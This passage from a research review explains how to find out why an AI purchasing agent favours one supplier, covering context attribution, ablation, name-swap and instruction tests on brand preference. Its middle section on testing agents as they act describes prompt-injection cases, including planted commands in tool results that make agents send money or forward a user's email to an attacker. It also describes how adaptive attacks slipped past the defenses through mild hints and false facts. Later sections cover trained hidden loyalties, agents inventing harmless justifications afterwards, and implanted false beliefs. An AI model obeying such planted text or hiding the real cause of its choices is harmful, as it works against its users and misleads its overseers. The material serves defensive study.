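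3. After enough repeats, fit the formula log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is 1 if source i stayed in and 0 if it didn't.

The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. This works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and ContextCite found them with 32 random removals, compared with the 98 that leave-one-out would have needed.

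Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarization datasets. With 32 removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out and three methods that need less compute. One of those three adds up the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that control how much each token draws on the others. It did nearly as well as ContextCite on one model but poorly on the other, so it isn't a reliable substitute. When the researchers injected instructions into the context, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

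Later methods reduce computation by reusing work between passes, scoring large blocks before small ones, or using a smaller model in place of the large one. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores single tokens. These shortcuts usually have no guarantee of accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides one for leave-one-out scores. Its method gradually reduces the influence of tokens instead of deleting them, and uses the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes. The number of model calls depends on the error the user will accept, not on the length of the context, and halving that error roughly doubles the calls.

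The guarantee assumes stability, which roughly means that the complicated joint effects of many tokens are small. Liaw and colleagues found signs of stability in a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The method also needs access to the model's internals. Because it estimates leave-one-out scores, it has the same main weakness they do.

### When two pages carry the same praise

Suppose the agent reads two pages, A and B, that both praise supplier C. The probability that it buys from C is 0.80 with both pages in the context, 0.78 without A, 0.77 without B, and 0.25 with neither. Either page alone keeps the probability almost as high as both do, so the leave-one-out scores are only 0.02 for A and 0.03 for B. These scores make both pages look unimportant, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.55.

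Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by removing the sources one after another in every possible order and averaging each source's effect:

| Order of removal | Drop when A goes | Drop when B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 | 0.78 − 0.25 = 0.53 |
| B, then A | 0.77 − 0.25 = 0.52 | 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.27 | 0.28 |

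The two values add up to 0.55, the effect of the pair. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but leave-one-out scores can add up to far less, as they do here, or far more, as they did for the copied tool definitions.

Leave-one-out can also give too little credit when agents in a team make overlapping contributions. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which two roles received 3 and 11 points under the reference calculation but 0 and 8 under leave-one-out.

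Page A's Shapley value of 0.27 is its share of the credit. It doesn't predict the effect of deleting A alone, which still lowers the probability by only 0.02. The company can use the Shapley value as a sign that A is worth removing along with B.

The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of sources grows. Ten sources can form 1,024 contexts, and 98 sentences can form about 3 × 10²⁹. Researchers therefore sample the orders at random. *TracLLM* (2025) points out that in long contexts a small sample gives poor results and a large one takes too much computation. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses the scores to shorten contexts, found leave-one-out a reasonable choice when computation is limited, but less accurate.

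ContextCite works well with two matching pages, since about a quarter of its random removals delete both. It would work poorly on a promotional campaign with ten matching pages. If any one of them is enough to keep the probability at 0.80, the effect appears only when all ten are gone. That happens in one removal out of 1,024, so a batch of 32 has about a 3% chance of including such a removal. Shapley values would give each page 0.055, which is correct but easy to overlook. Treating the ten pages as one source is better and gives a leave-one-out score of 0.55, but someone first has to notice that the pages belong together.

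### Testing an agent as it acts

Three recent systems apply this kind of test while an agent is working. They are meant to stop injected instructions, so they look for text that takes control of an action rather than text that makes one supplier look a little better. All three were tried on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with commands planted in some tool results.

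Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare each tool result with the user's request. When the agent is about to do something with consequences, such as sending money, the software computes leave-one-out scores for the request and for every tool result. Normally the request scores highest, because without it the agent would have little reason to act. After a successful injection, the request's score collapses and one tool result dominates. The software flags a tool result if

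score(tool result) > score(request) − τ,

where τ is a margin that the company can set. It is zero by default, and raising it flags more results. A second model then removes commands from the flagged text, and the agent decides again.

Before that second decision, the software also blanks out the agent's reasoning from after it read the flagged text. Without this step, attacks succeeded in 1.75% of cases instead of 0.29%. In one example, the agent had read a landlord's notice containing a command to send money. The software removed the command, but the agent's reasoning still included the plan, and the agent sent the money anyway.

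Commercial models rarely provide the probabilities needed for the scores, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, computes them instead. This is reasonable for commands that would sway almost any model, but it could fail for a trained loyalty to C. The smaller model wouldn't have that loyalty, so its scores could miss whatever triggers it.

CausalArmor also has the weakness of leave-one-out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread influence over several sources so that none stands out, and they suggest testing groups of sources or using Shapley-style methods. They expect such attacks to be difficult, since a planted command usually needs one decisive sentence. A set of similar reviews praising a supplier could escape detection more easily, because praise doesn't need such a sentence.

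*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every source but makes it less able to direct the agent. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, a second model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into descriptions of what the text says, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also plays down claims that one step is necessary for another. The agent then decides again from the rewritten text, and the software blocks the original call if the agent no longer proposes it or an equivalent one.

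Rerunning the agent with the rewritten text comes close to showing whether it obeyed a command or weighed the facts. The rewritten text still contains supplier C's price and delivery time, so the agent should still buy from C if it chose C for those reasons, but not if it was following a command to order all paper from C. The rerun also keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged. Otherwise the agent might run different searches, and nobody could tell whether the rewritten text or the new searches had changed its choice.

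AttriGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set of tests on four models. An attacking program then tried up to 200 versions of each attack on 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3, compared with 25% to 82% against the other defenses tested. Every successful attack got the agent to visit a certain website by mildly hinting that more information was available there. The hint contained no command for AttriGuard to weaken, and the visit looked like part of the user's task. A review that subtly steers an agent toward supplier C could get past AttriGuard for the same reason.

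He et al. also exclude cases where the attack affects only what the agent writes, and cases where the user lets outside text fully determine the action. A request to buy from whichever supplier the reviews recommend would nearly fall under the second exclusion.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs tests at tool boundaries, the points where a tool result has entered the context but the agent hasn't yet acted on it. The software saves the agent's state and can run up to four trials without carrying out any actions. Two trials use the user's request, and two replace it with a fixed question about whether the tool result contains an attempt to direct the agent. In each pair, one trial uses the original tool result and the other uses a copy with the command-like passages removed.

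The main score comes from the two trials with the user's request. It is 1 if the agent no longer proposes the action once the command-like passages are removed, and 0 if it still does. The software raises an alarm if this score is 1 and the agent also proposes an action that depends on those passages in the trials with the fixed question. The software also looks for trends over three boundaries, because an agent may read a command early and act on it later.

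In one test, a calendar entry told the agent to read the user's email and forward it to an attacker. The agent's first two proposals, to look up a contact and create an event, appeared with or without the planted command. Its third, to read unread email, appeared only when the command was present. The software blocked that step and let the agent finish the scheduling task from the cleaned entry.

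With AgentSentry in place, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models tested, but it did less well on longer tasks. In 96 tasks where the planted text had to act after a delay, through stored memory or in combination with other text, 11 attacks succeeded. Two of 19 attacks designed around AgentSentry's own mechanisms also succeeded, both by presenting a false detail about a recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry checks whether an action depends on a command, so a false claim about supplier C's delivery record would probably pass too.

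Zhang and colleagues also ran the other two systems on AgentDojo, and got much worse results than their developers had. All the figures in the table are for that benchmark, with fixed attacks:

| | CausalArmor | AttriGuard | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test changes | Deletes one source at a time | Rewrites tool results to weaken commands | Removes command-like passages |
| Fixed AgentDojo attacks that succeeded in the system's own paper | 0–0.6% | 0% | 0% |
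| Fixed AgentDojo attacks that succeeded in the tests by Zhang and colleagues | 12–13% | 1.5–7.3% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks disturbed in the tests by Zhang and colleagues | 45–66% | 21–26% | 2–5% |
| Running time on AgentDojo compared with no defense, in the system's own paper | 1.2–1.3 times on harmless tasks | About 3 times under attack | 2.2 times on harmless tasks, 1.9 under attack |

Part of the gap may come from differences in setup. Zhang and colleagues used different models and a newer version of the benchmark with more attacks, while He and colleagues left out 62 attack cases that fell outside their system's purpose. Zhang and colleagues were also comparing rivals with their own system. Still, the range is a reason for a company to measure false alarms on its own tasks first. If a test flags half of all harmless tasks, a flag on supplier C's page means little. None of the three papers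 reports a test on ordinary promotional text, where the right answer would be a degree of influence rather than attack or no attack.

### Why the agent's own account is weaker evidence

Asking the agent why it chose C, or looking at the pages it cites, would take much less work but may not identify the page that caused the choice. A citation normally identifies a page that supports the answer, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call corroborative attribution. They call identifying the page that caused the answer contributive attribution. An agent might cite C's price list, which does support the purchase, when the award sentence on another page caused it to choose C. If the agent misreads a page and makes a false statement, deleting that page would change the statement, but there may be no page that supports it.

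An agent's stated reasons have the same problem. He et al. argue that an agent controlled by injected text can invent a harmless justification afterward, though they don't test this. The sponsored flight recommendations give some direct evidence that an agent's answer can omit a cause, since the models often didn't mention the sponsorship.

An agent's reasoning can also influence its later choices, as the landlord example shows. Reading that reasoning may reveal how a claim on a page led to a purchase, but the agent may have copied its reasons from the page. For example, an agent that says it bought C because C is reliable could be repeating C's advertising.

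The agent's explanation is still useful for deciding what to test first. The company can delete the page that the agent cites and see whether the choice changes. If it doesn't, that page may have had no influence, or another page may have made the same point. If the agent gives delivery time as its reason but the award sentence has by far the highest score, the company should doubt the stated reason.

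### The same page in another model

All these scores compare sources within one model. To find out whether the award sentence would sway any model or affects this one unusually strongly, perhaps as a trigger for a trained loyalty, the company has to make the same deletion on a reference model. The four-cell comparison then subtracts the reference model's score from the award sentence's score of 0.50.

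A low score is also ambiguous, because a source can score low either when it is irrelevant or when the model already knows what it says, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They trained models further on a set of cybersecurity documents, then built 1,987 test questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents outside the training set. The scores from four attribution methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, did not reliably distinguish the passages the model had already learned from the others.

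The further training also changed which sources appeared to matter. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers compared each method's ranking of the sources before and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 across the four methods. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since ContextCite, for example, deletes sources at random, but the page alone can't explain why it gets a low score.

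The purchasing company would find an order from C hardest to interpret if every source scored close to zero. The preference might be in the weights, or several pages might have the same effect, so that removing any one of them barely changes the result. The company would have to remove all the suspect pages together to find out.

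## What preference remains when the suspect inputs are removed or swapped?

Besides testing sources one at a time, the company can make larger changes to the context, rerun the paper order after each one, and see how much of supplier C's 70% share is left. Each change is an ablation, which means removing or neutralizing one part of the context and running the decision again. Five of them cover most of the likely explanations:

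1. Neutralize the suspect page. The company replaces the page that mentions C's award with one that gives the same price and delivery time but leaves out the award. Simply deleting the page would also remove facts the agent needs, and C might lose orders for that reason alone.
2. Remove all web text. The agent sees only the five names, with the same price and delivery time for each.
3. Replace the names with neutral codes. The pages return, but a code stands in for each supplier's name.
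4. Swap the names. The pages return again, with C's name and supplier D's name exchanged everywhere and all other text left in place.
5. Ask with no documents at all. The agent gets no pages and no list, only a request to name good suppliers of printer paper.

Each run needs a clean session and saved copies of the pages, and the order of the suppliers must change from run to run. The table gives invented figures for how often the agent would choose C in the first four tests under each of four explanations.

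| Test | C's name is the cause | One page is the cause | Several pages with the same praise are the cause | The name and one page both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Suspect page neutralized | 70% | 20% | 70% | 49% |
| All web text removed | 70% | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Names replaced with codes (share of the option with C's text) | 20% | 70% | 70% | 38% |
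| C's and D's names swapped (share of the option named C) | 70% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 42% |

If the agent still favors C 70% of the time after the company neutralizes the page, the cause could be C's name or other pages with the same content. Removing all web text separates these explanations. If the rate then falls to 20%, the agent needed the text to favor C, though the text may have contained a trigger for a trained-in preference.

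### Exchanging the names

The identity swap puts D's name on C's text and C's name on D's. If the agent keeps buying from the supplier called C, its preference comes from something the model already associates with that name. If it switches to D, which now has C's original text, its preference comes from the input. Blankenstein and colleagues reversed this test by swapping two tools' descriptions and keeping their names in place.

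Most results will fall somewhere in between. Let N be the factor by which C's name raises the odds of choosing C over D, and T the factor by which C's text does. Then

odds of C over D in the original context = N × T
odds of C over D after the swap = N ÷ T.

Multiplying the two odds gives N², and dividing the first by the second gives T². In the last column of the table, C has 70% and D has 7.5% in the original context, so the odds are about 9.3. After the swap, C has 42% and D has 26%, so the odds are about 1.6. N is therefore √(9.3 × 1.6), or about 3.9, and T is √(9.3 ÷ 1.6), or about 2.4. The name had a larger effect than the text, even though C's share fell by 28 points after the swap.

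The test with neutral codes can check this calculation. With the names gone, the option with C's text should beat the one with D's by about 2.4 to 1. A very different ratio would mean that the name and the text don't act independently. For example, praise for a recycling process might be convincing only under the name of a company known for recycling.

*The Popular Get More Popular* applied the swap to real product pages. For each of 24 shopping questions, the researchers took five pages from brands' own websites and, in one of them, replaced the brand, product, technologies, codes and web address with placeholders. They filled the placeholders with different names and had four models rank the five pages, with web search off and the page order balanced. The page ranked 0.44 places higher with its real names than with invented ones, and the brand name alone accounted for 0.30 of those places.

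The page also ranked higher under another real company's name than under an invented one, by 0.19 places even when the real brand was a less popular one. A more popular brand did only 0.05 places better than the less popular one, a difference that chance could explain. The models seemed to favor known names over unknown ones, with little further effect from how popular the name was. The wrong company's name could also have made the page look odd, but this mismatch lowered it by only 0.08 places, which was not statistically significant.

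A preference that follows the name can still come from the context. If a system prompt or stored note contains an instruction to favor C, and the company swaps names only in the supplier pages, the agent will keep choosing C. The swap has to cover everywhere the names appear.

### When the text gives the name away

Neutral codes are meant to stop the model from using what it knows about a supplier, but the remaining text may still identify the supplier. *The Popular Get More Popular* tested this by giving the models the pages with all names replaced and asking which brand each belonged to. The models were right 38% of the time. This probably overstates how often they recognize a brand while ranking, since the question invited them to guess. The pages they recognized more often also didn't benefit more from showing their true names.

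The company could ask its agent the same question about C's page. If the agent usually recognizes C, a preference that remains when the codes are used could still come from the model's knowledge of C.

The codes can also introduce a preference, because a model may favor the letter A whatever it stands for. Assigning the codes at random in each run avoids this problem. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, could not separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its place in the list as planned, because the models didn't return usable probabilities.

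### Asking with nothing to read

Without pages or a list, the agent has to supply the brand names itself. This test measures which brands the model recalls, which can differ from the brands it prefers, even though the test might look like the purest measure of what is in the weights.

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories, including cordless drills and hiking jackets. Web search was off, and each request began a new session. They repeated each question 40 times per model, producing 1,200 lists.

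DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of drills, while Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared. L.L.Bean never appeared in the lists of jackets. Except for boat cruises, a brand's salience, a market-research measure of its prominence, had little to do with how high the models ranked it. Google search interest was the best predictor, followed by how much people discussed the brand online. Malthouse and colleagues point out that these correlations don't establish what caused the recommendations.

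The models did name the missing brands when given different requests. When requests described a realistic shopper's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. The figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5% when the researchers used language from the brands' own marketing, without trying to represent realistic shoppers. So an agent that never names supplier C in an empty session could still favor C when a page or request contains the right cue.

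In another example, from Chu and Hou's study, three models consistently chose a brand that they seldom recalled in Chinese. When asked in Chinese for the top five sunscreen brands, the models included EltaMD in at most 20% of their lists. But when they were given a list of EltaMD and nine invented brands, they chose EltaMD every time, in both Chinese and English.

The reverse can happen when an agent relies on a search step. Chu and Hou built a simple one that sent the models the products whose text best matched the request. The real brand's average rank was 8.5 among ten products. It was never in the top five, so the models never recommended it when the search step sent only five products. When the step sent all ten, the models chose the real brand every time. A live agent may show no preference for C because its search never returns C.

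If the agent names C in every empty session, that is weak evidence of a loyalty to C, because all six models named the same five brands of drill in every empty session.

### What fills the gap

Removing the text leaves an unnatural request, because real suppliers rarely have identical prices, delivery times and descriptions. The agent still has to pick one, and it may rely on something that hardly affected its choice before.

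List order is the most common example. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the product information gave it little basis for choosing. If C is always first in the list, removing all web text could therefore strengthen the agent's preference for C, which would look like a trained preference that the text had been masking. In the identity swap, D would take C's place in the list as well as its pages, so a preference for the first option would look like a response to the text. Shuffling the list prevents both mistakes.

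The size of the position effect depends on the model and its settings. Most models in the hotel audit were nearly neutral about position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended the first hotel about 26 percentage points more often. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found, across 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort, so the company should use the same effort setting in every test.

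Allouah and colleagues designed their mock shop, called ACES, to estimate such influences separately. They shuffled the positions of eight products, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "sponsored" at random. They then fitted a formula that gives each product a score:

score = position effect + label effect + effects of price, rating and review count + θ.

The chance of choosing a product is proportional to the exponential of its score. The term θ is the product's remaining appeal after the formula accounts for everything the researchers varied. It corresponds to what is left of C's lead after the ablations and is just as ambiguous, because a high θ could come from the brand name, the wording of the title or the product's picture.

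The other terms could be large. When the marketplace labelled a product "overall pick", its chance of selection rose from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "sponsored" label lowered it to 8–9%. Claude chose a product about five times as often in the second or third column of the top row as in the bottom right corner. Moving the product to the top left corner produced only half of that increase, so no position on the page can safely be treated as neutral for C.

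Later tests used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. The newer models were better than earlier ones at simple tasks with one clearly best product, and products' market shares sometimes shifted drastically from one version to the next. Position effects remained strong but differed between developers and versions. Agents still avoided products labeled as sponsored and favored those labeled as the marketplace's own picks.

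If C's share jumps after a model update while the listings stay the same, the cause is in the new model, but the jump alone doesn't suggest a loyalty. Any ablation results from the old version are out of date.

An agent's supposed identity is another input, and it can remain after all web text is removed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated a company more strongly with positive words when a prompt told them they were that company's model. The preference reversed when the prompt assigned them a rival's identity, and extended even to an invented company. These were word associations rather than purchases. Still, if C or its parent company developed the model, the company should test the agent without the line that says who made it.

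### Famous brands win ties

Suppose the company has controlled for all of this, and the agent still prefers C's name. Chu and Hou's results are the best reason not to call that preference suspicious. The real brand won every trial in their skincare lists, and also in those for USB cables and AA batteries, where buyers can easily compare specifications. Ordinary familiarity can evidently produce a stronger preference than the agent's 70% for C.

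The brand mattered far less when the products differed. In head-to-head tests, the real brand won about 97% of trials when both products had equally good or equally bad specifications, but only 3% when its specifications were worse. Across 14,395 trials with ranked lists, rating, price and review count explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, position explained 6.5%, and brand explained 1.2%.

The small figure for brand averages conditions where brand had almost no effect with one where it had a large effect. Products with high specifications ranked first and those with low specifications ranked near the bottom, whatever their names. With medium specifications, the real brand ranked 1.5 on average and an invented brand 5.6. The 82.4% also depends on how widely the researchers varied the specifications, and it would be zero in a test with only identical products.

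These results suggest checking how much C's name is worth to the agent. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needed a price 7.3% lower, or 1.6 times as many reviews, to win half its contests with the real one. An agent that keeps buying from C when equally good paper costs 30% less elsewhere has a much stronger preference than that. But with the smallest rating advantage in the study, the invented brand won 92% of contests with GPT-4o-mini and only 22% with Claude Sonnet. Because models differ this much, the company needs to test other brands on its own agent to find the ordinary range of brand preference.

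An agent that switches options for a small discount may still have a trained loyalty, since a loyalty created by a small bonus during training would affect only choices between nearly equal options.

Using invented brands as rivals is also a problem because the models may have been avoiding unknown names rather than favoring the known one. Chu and Hou argue against this, since a tiny advantage should not be enough to overcome a strong distrust of unknown names. They add that invented rivals beat Duracell's batteries more easily than Anker's cables, which a general penalty on unknown names would not explain. But a mild distrust that acts only in ties would also be easy to overcome, and the two brands sell different products. The small difference between more and less popular brands in *The Popular Get More Popular* fits a mild distrust rather well. If C is the only supplier the model has heard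 of, this distrust alone could explain C's lead.

### Comparing C with brands of similar fame

A better comparison uses the names of real suppliers about as well known as C. The company puts each name on C's text, in the same positions, and calculates N. If C's name multiplies the odds by 3.9 and the other names multiply them by 3 to 5, C is benefiting from ordinary familiarity. If the other names' factors are all close to 1, C's advantage is unusual.

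With 19 matched brands, C would come out on top by chance one time in 20 if it were no different from the rest. (Each N also needs enough runs to be reliable.)

The choice of matched brands affects the answer. Search interest is a reasonable measure of fame. It was the best predictor in the recall study, and *The Popular Get More Popular* also found that AI search engines mentioned a brand more often if people searched for it more on Google. That advantage was about the same with web search on or off. Advertising budgets would be a poorer measure, because they predicted little in the recall study once Malthouse and colleagues accounted for the others.

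Equally famous brands can have different reputations, too. For drills and jackets, the models in the recall study tended to recommend premium brands such as DeWalt and Patagonia over mass-market ones such as Black+Decker and L.L.Bean. If people widely regard C as the most reliable paper supplier, the agent could choose it over equally famous rivals even if no one trained the agent to favor it. The matched brands should therefore have similar prices and similar reputations for quality.

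Testing the same brands on another developer's model can help explain why one brand has an unusual advantage. The AI newsletter Latent Space asked seven models, with web search on, for recommendations in 161 categories. In 28 of them, all seven models had the same first choice, which could reflect shared training data or the same web pages. For coding agents, however, Anthropic's models favored Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's models favored OpenAI's Codex, though OpenAI's models sometimes recommended Claude.

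That split could come from training, from a prompt that tells each model who made it, or from differences in what the models searched for and read. Fame alone can't explain it, since each product is equally famous whichever model is asked. To narrow down the cause, a tester could give both models the same saved pages, remove any mention of their developers from the prompts, and swap the two products' names.

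## Does a preference that survives contrary instructions and rewording come from training?

Removing pages and swapping names requires saved copies and many reruns. A quicker test is to tell the purchasing agent to ignore supplier C's name, or to reword the request for paper, and see whether it still orders from C. The reasoning is that the weights stay the same however anyone phrases the task, so a trained preference should persist despite rewording or an instruction to drop it. One that comes from a sentence on a web page should fade when someone rewrites the sentence or warns the agent about it.

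Contrary instructions and rewording are separate tests, and they can give different results. A contrary instruction opposes the preference and leaves the rest of the context unchanged. Rewording changes the words of the request, the pages or the tool descriptions but keeps their meaning. An agent might ignore a contrary instruction and still change its choice when "best supplier" becomes "top supplier".

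### Telling the model to be fair

Code generation offers a fairly clean example of a preference that comes from the weights. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write programs for tasks such as speech recognition. The requests named no provider and included no documents, yet about 79% of the speech recognition programs used Google's services. They measured this concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one. Asking for a fair and objective answer didn't significantly lower any model's index, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.86 to 0.88.

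In other tasks the user supplied code that already relied on one provider. The models sometimes replaced that provider's service with another's, although nobody had asked them to. This happened in only 2% of all responses, so the researchers tested their instructions on 200 prompts chosen to include many such swaps:

| Instruction | Swaps by GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 29.9% |
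| Be fair and objective | 35.8% | 43.6% |
| Don't change the service | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Use this particular service | 7.5% | 10.0% |

Asking for fairness made the swaps more common, while naming the service to use prevented about two thirds of them. The weights were the same throughout, so the result depended on the instruction. (The swaps may not express quite the same preference as the programs written from scratch, since the providers that the models swapped in did not significantly correlate with the ones they otherwise favored.)

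*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models chose among news articles about 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed the choices. Telling the models not to favor any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. In a shopping task, however, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritize price raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. Khan and colleagues point out that they gave the model a goal in the shopping task, but asked it to disregard its own preference in the news task. Song and colleagues also reduced models' preferences for certain sources, using a prompt that countered the models' preconceptions about those sources.

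A trained habit can persist despite an exact instruction against it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 wrote 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words even when explicitly told to avoid them, and that models from different developers differed in how well they could suppress the habit.

### Warning it about persuasive text

The closest comparison for preferences that come from the input is BiasRecBench, a benchmark for recommendation agents. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models small sets of products, job candidates or research papers in which one option was slightly better than the others. They then attached a cue, such as a best-seller label or a famous employer, to a worse option. Because they chose that option at random, a trained preference for a particular product can't explain any tendency to pick it.

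They also ran GPT-4o with a system prompt that warned it about popularity, claims of authority, brand prestige and several other influences. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each cue cost:

| Task and cue | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, popularity | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, authority | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Hiring, prestigious background | 10.0 | 1.0 |
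| Paper review, authority | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Paper review, popularity | 8.0 | 4.5 |

Across all nine combinations tested, the average loss fell from 11.5 points to 3.0. The effect that came from the input therefore shrank by about three quarters, while a request for fairness hardly changed the trained preference for certain providers. This difference matches the proposed signature.

But the warning described the cues in detail, whereas the request for fairness did not mention providers. Earlier results also show that instructions weaken some preferences caused by the input much more than others. Asking for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated the influence of a sponsor in the system prompt. Telling models to ignore commands in their sources barely reduced the influence of misleading product pages, most of which contained no commands. An instruction seems to work best when it correctly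 describes what is swaying the model or tells the model what to do instead, and someone can write such an instruction whether the preference comes from training or from the input.

### The same content, trained or prompted

A fairer comparison gives a model the same content through training and through a prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. For each fact, they trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They gave another copy the most convincing of 20 system prompts. Both copies used the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

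The researchers then told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell only slightly in the trained models but substantially in the prompted ones. The trained models also held on to the belief better in a four-turn debate with another model.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with personas, such as a sarcastic or a poetic assistant. They gave each of 11 personas to three small models, either by system prompt or by training, and then told the models in eight ways to drop any role-play. The prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained ones mostly stayed in character.

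These experiments are the best evidence for the signature because the researchers knew where each belief or persona came from. But they tested beliefs and manners rather than purchases, and the training was deliberate and intensive. Less training can leave a weaker effect. Maiya and colleagues had each model continue a conversation that its original version had begun in an ordinary tone, then used a classifier to check for the persona. The classifier's scores for the three models, where 1 is perfect recognition, were 0.66 to 0.84 after one stage of training and 0.86 to 0.95 after a second.

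Trained beliefs can also be brittle when they contradict basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. Similarly, the company may get two different answers about the same preference if it tells its agent "ignore the brand" and separately asks the agent to criticize its own recommendation.

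A model can also hold a claim from its context with some of the firmness of a trained belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the fact. They then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the new fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. When a user objected twice, the trained model held on to the tagged facts better than the original model did, but not as well as models trained on those particular facts. Training had made the model readier to absorb claims that came from its input. An agent with a similar habit could stubbornly defend a planted note about supplier C.

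### Rewording the request

When a company rewords its request, an agent's recommendations may change a lot, whether they come from training or from its inputs. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for business and consumer recommendations, with web search on. They measured the overlap between two lists as the share of brands on either list that appeared on both.

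| What changed between the two runs | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50–0.61 |
| Wording only, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (customer-management software) | 0.29 |
| A narrower request, another region or another language | 0.14 |
| The model, from one developer's to the other's | 0.33 |

Changing the wording altered the lists about as much as changing the model did, although the two comparisons used different sets of questions. Increasing the reasoning effort made almost no difference. The researchers work for Unusual, a company that operates in the market for tracking how AI assistants mention brands, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

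A preference for one brand can be stable even when the lists overlap little, because that brand could appear on every list while the rest change. But the low overlap means the company needs to rerun the original request for comparison. A fall in C's share from 70% to 60% after a rewording matters only if reruns of the original request stay closer to 70%. The company should also use saved pages, since a reworded request can lead to different searches and so to different pages.

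Rewording a request can also change a preference that lies in the weights. *LLM Whisperer* (2024) found that replacing at most seven words of a request with synonyms could make models mention a chosen brand more often. An automated search picked the synonyms for that purpose, so rewording without that aim should usually have less effect.

Rewording a request in a way that adds information is a different test, because the new information can itself change the model's choice. The brands that Malthouse and colleagues found missing from answers to general requests appeared once the request described a shopper's needs. Khan and colleagues found that models chose a product labeled as coming from BestBuy 51% of the time when it was a grocery item and 97% of the time when it was electronics. Changing "printer paper" to "recycled printer paper" could likewise weaken a trained preference for C if the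 model associates C with ordinary paper.

### Rewording the pages and tool descriptions

A persuasive claim can keep its effect after rewording because its meaning stays the same. Tang and colleagues drew their popularity labels for products from a list that included "#1 Best Seller", "Over 100k+ Sold" and "Viral on TikTok". The labels lowered accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points in all four main models they tested. In the hiring task, they had another model add an authority's endorsement to the weaker candidate's résumé, so the wording varied from case to case. Accuracy still fell by 5.5 to 42 points. They didn't compare individual phrasings, but the effect evidently didn't depend on one fixed phrase.

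Making a page's claims stronger or weaker can greatly change a model's preference, and the direction of the change depends on the model. In the skincare study, Chu and Hou wrote the claims of authority at three strengths. With Claude Sonnet, the invented brand beat the real one in 13.8% of trials with the subtle version, 55.0% with the moderate one and 8.8% with the aggressive one. With GPT-4o-mini, the invented brand won more often with each stronger version, rising from 15.0% of trials to 92.5%. If the company's rewriter turns a moderate claim into an aggressive one, the preference could seem to weaken in one model and strengthen in another.

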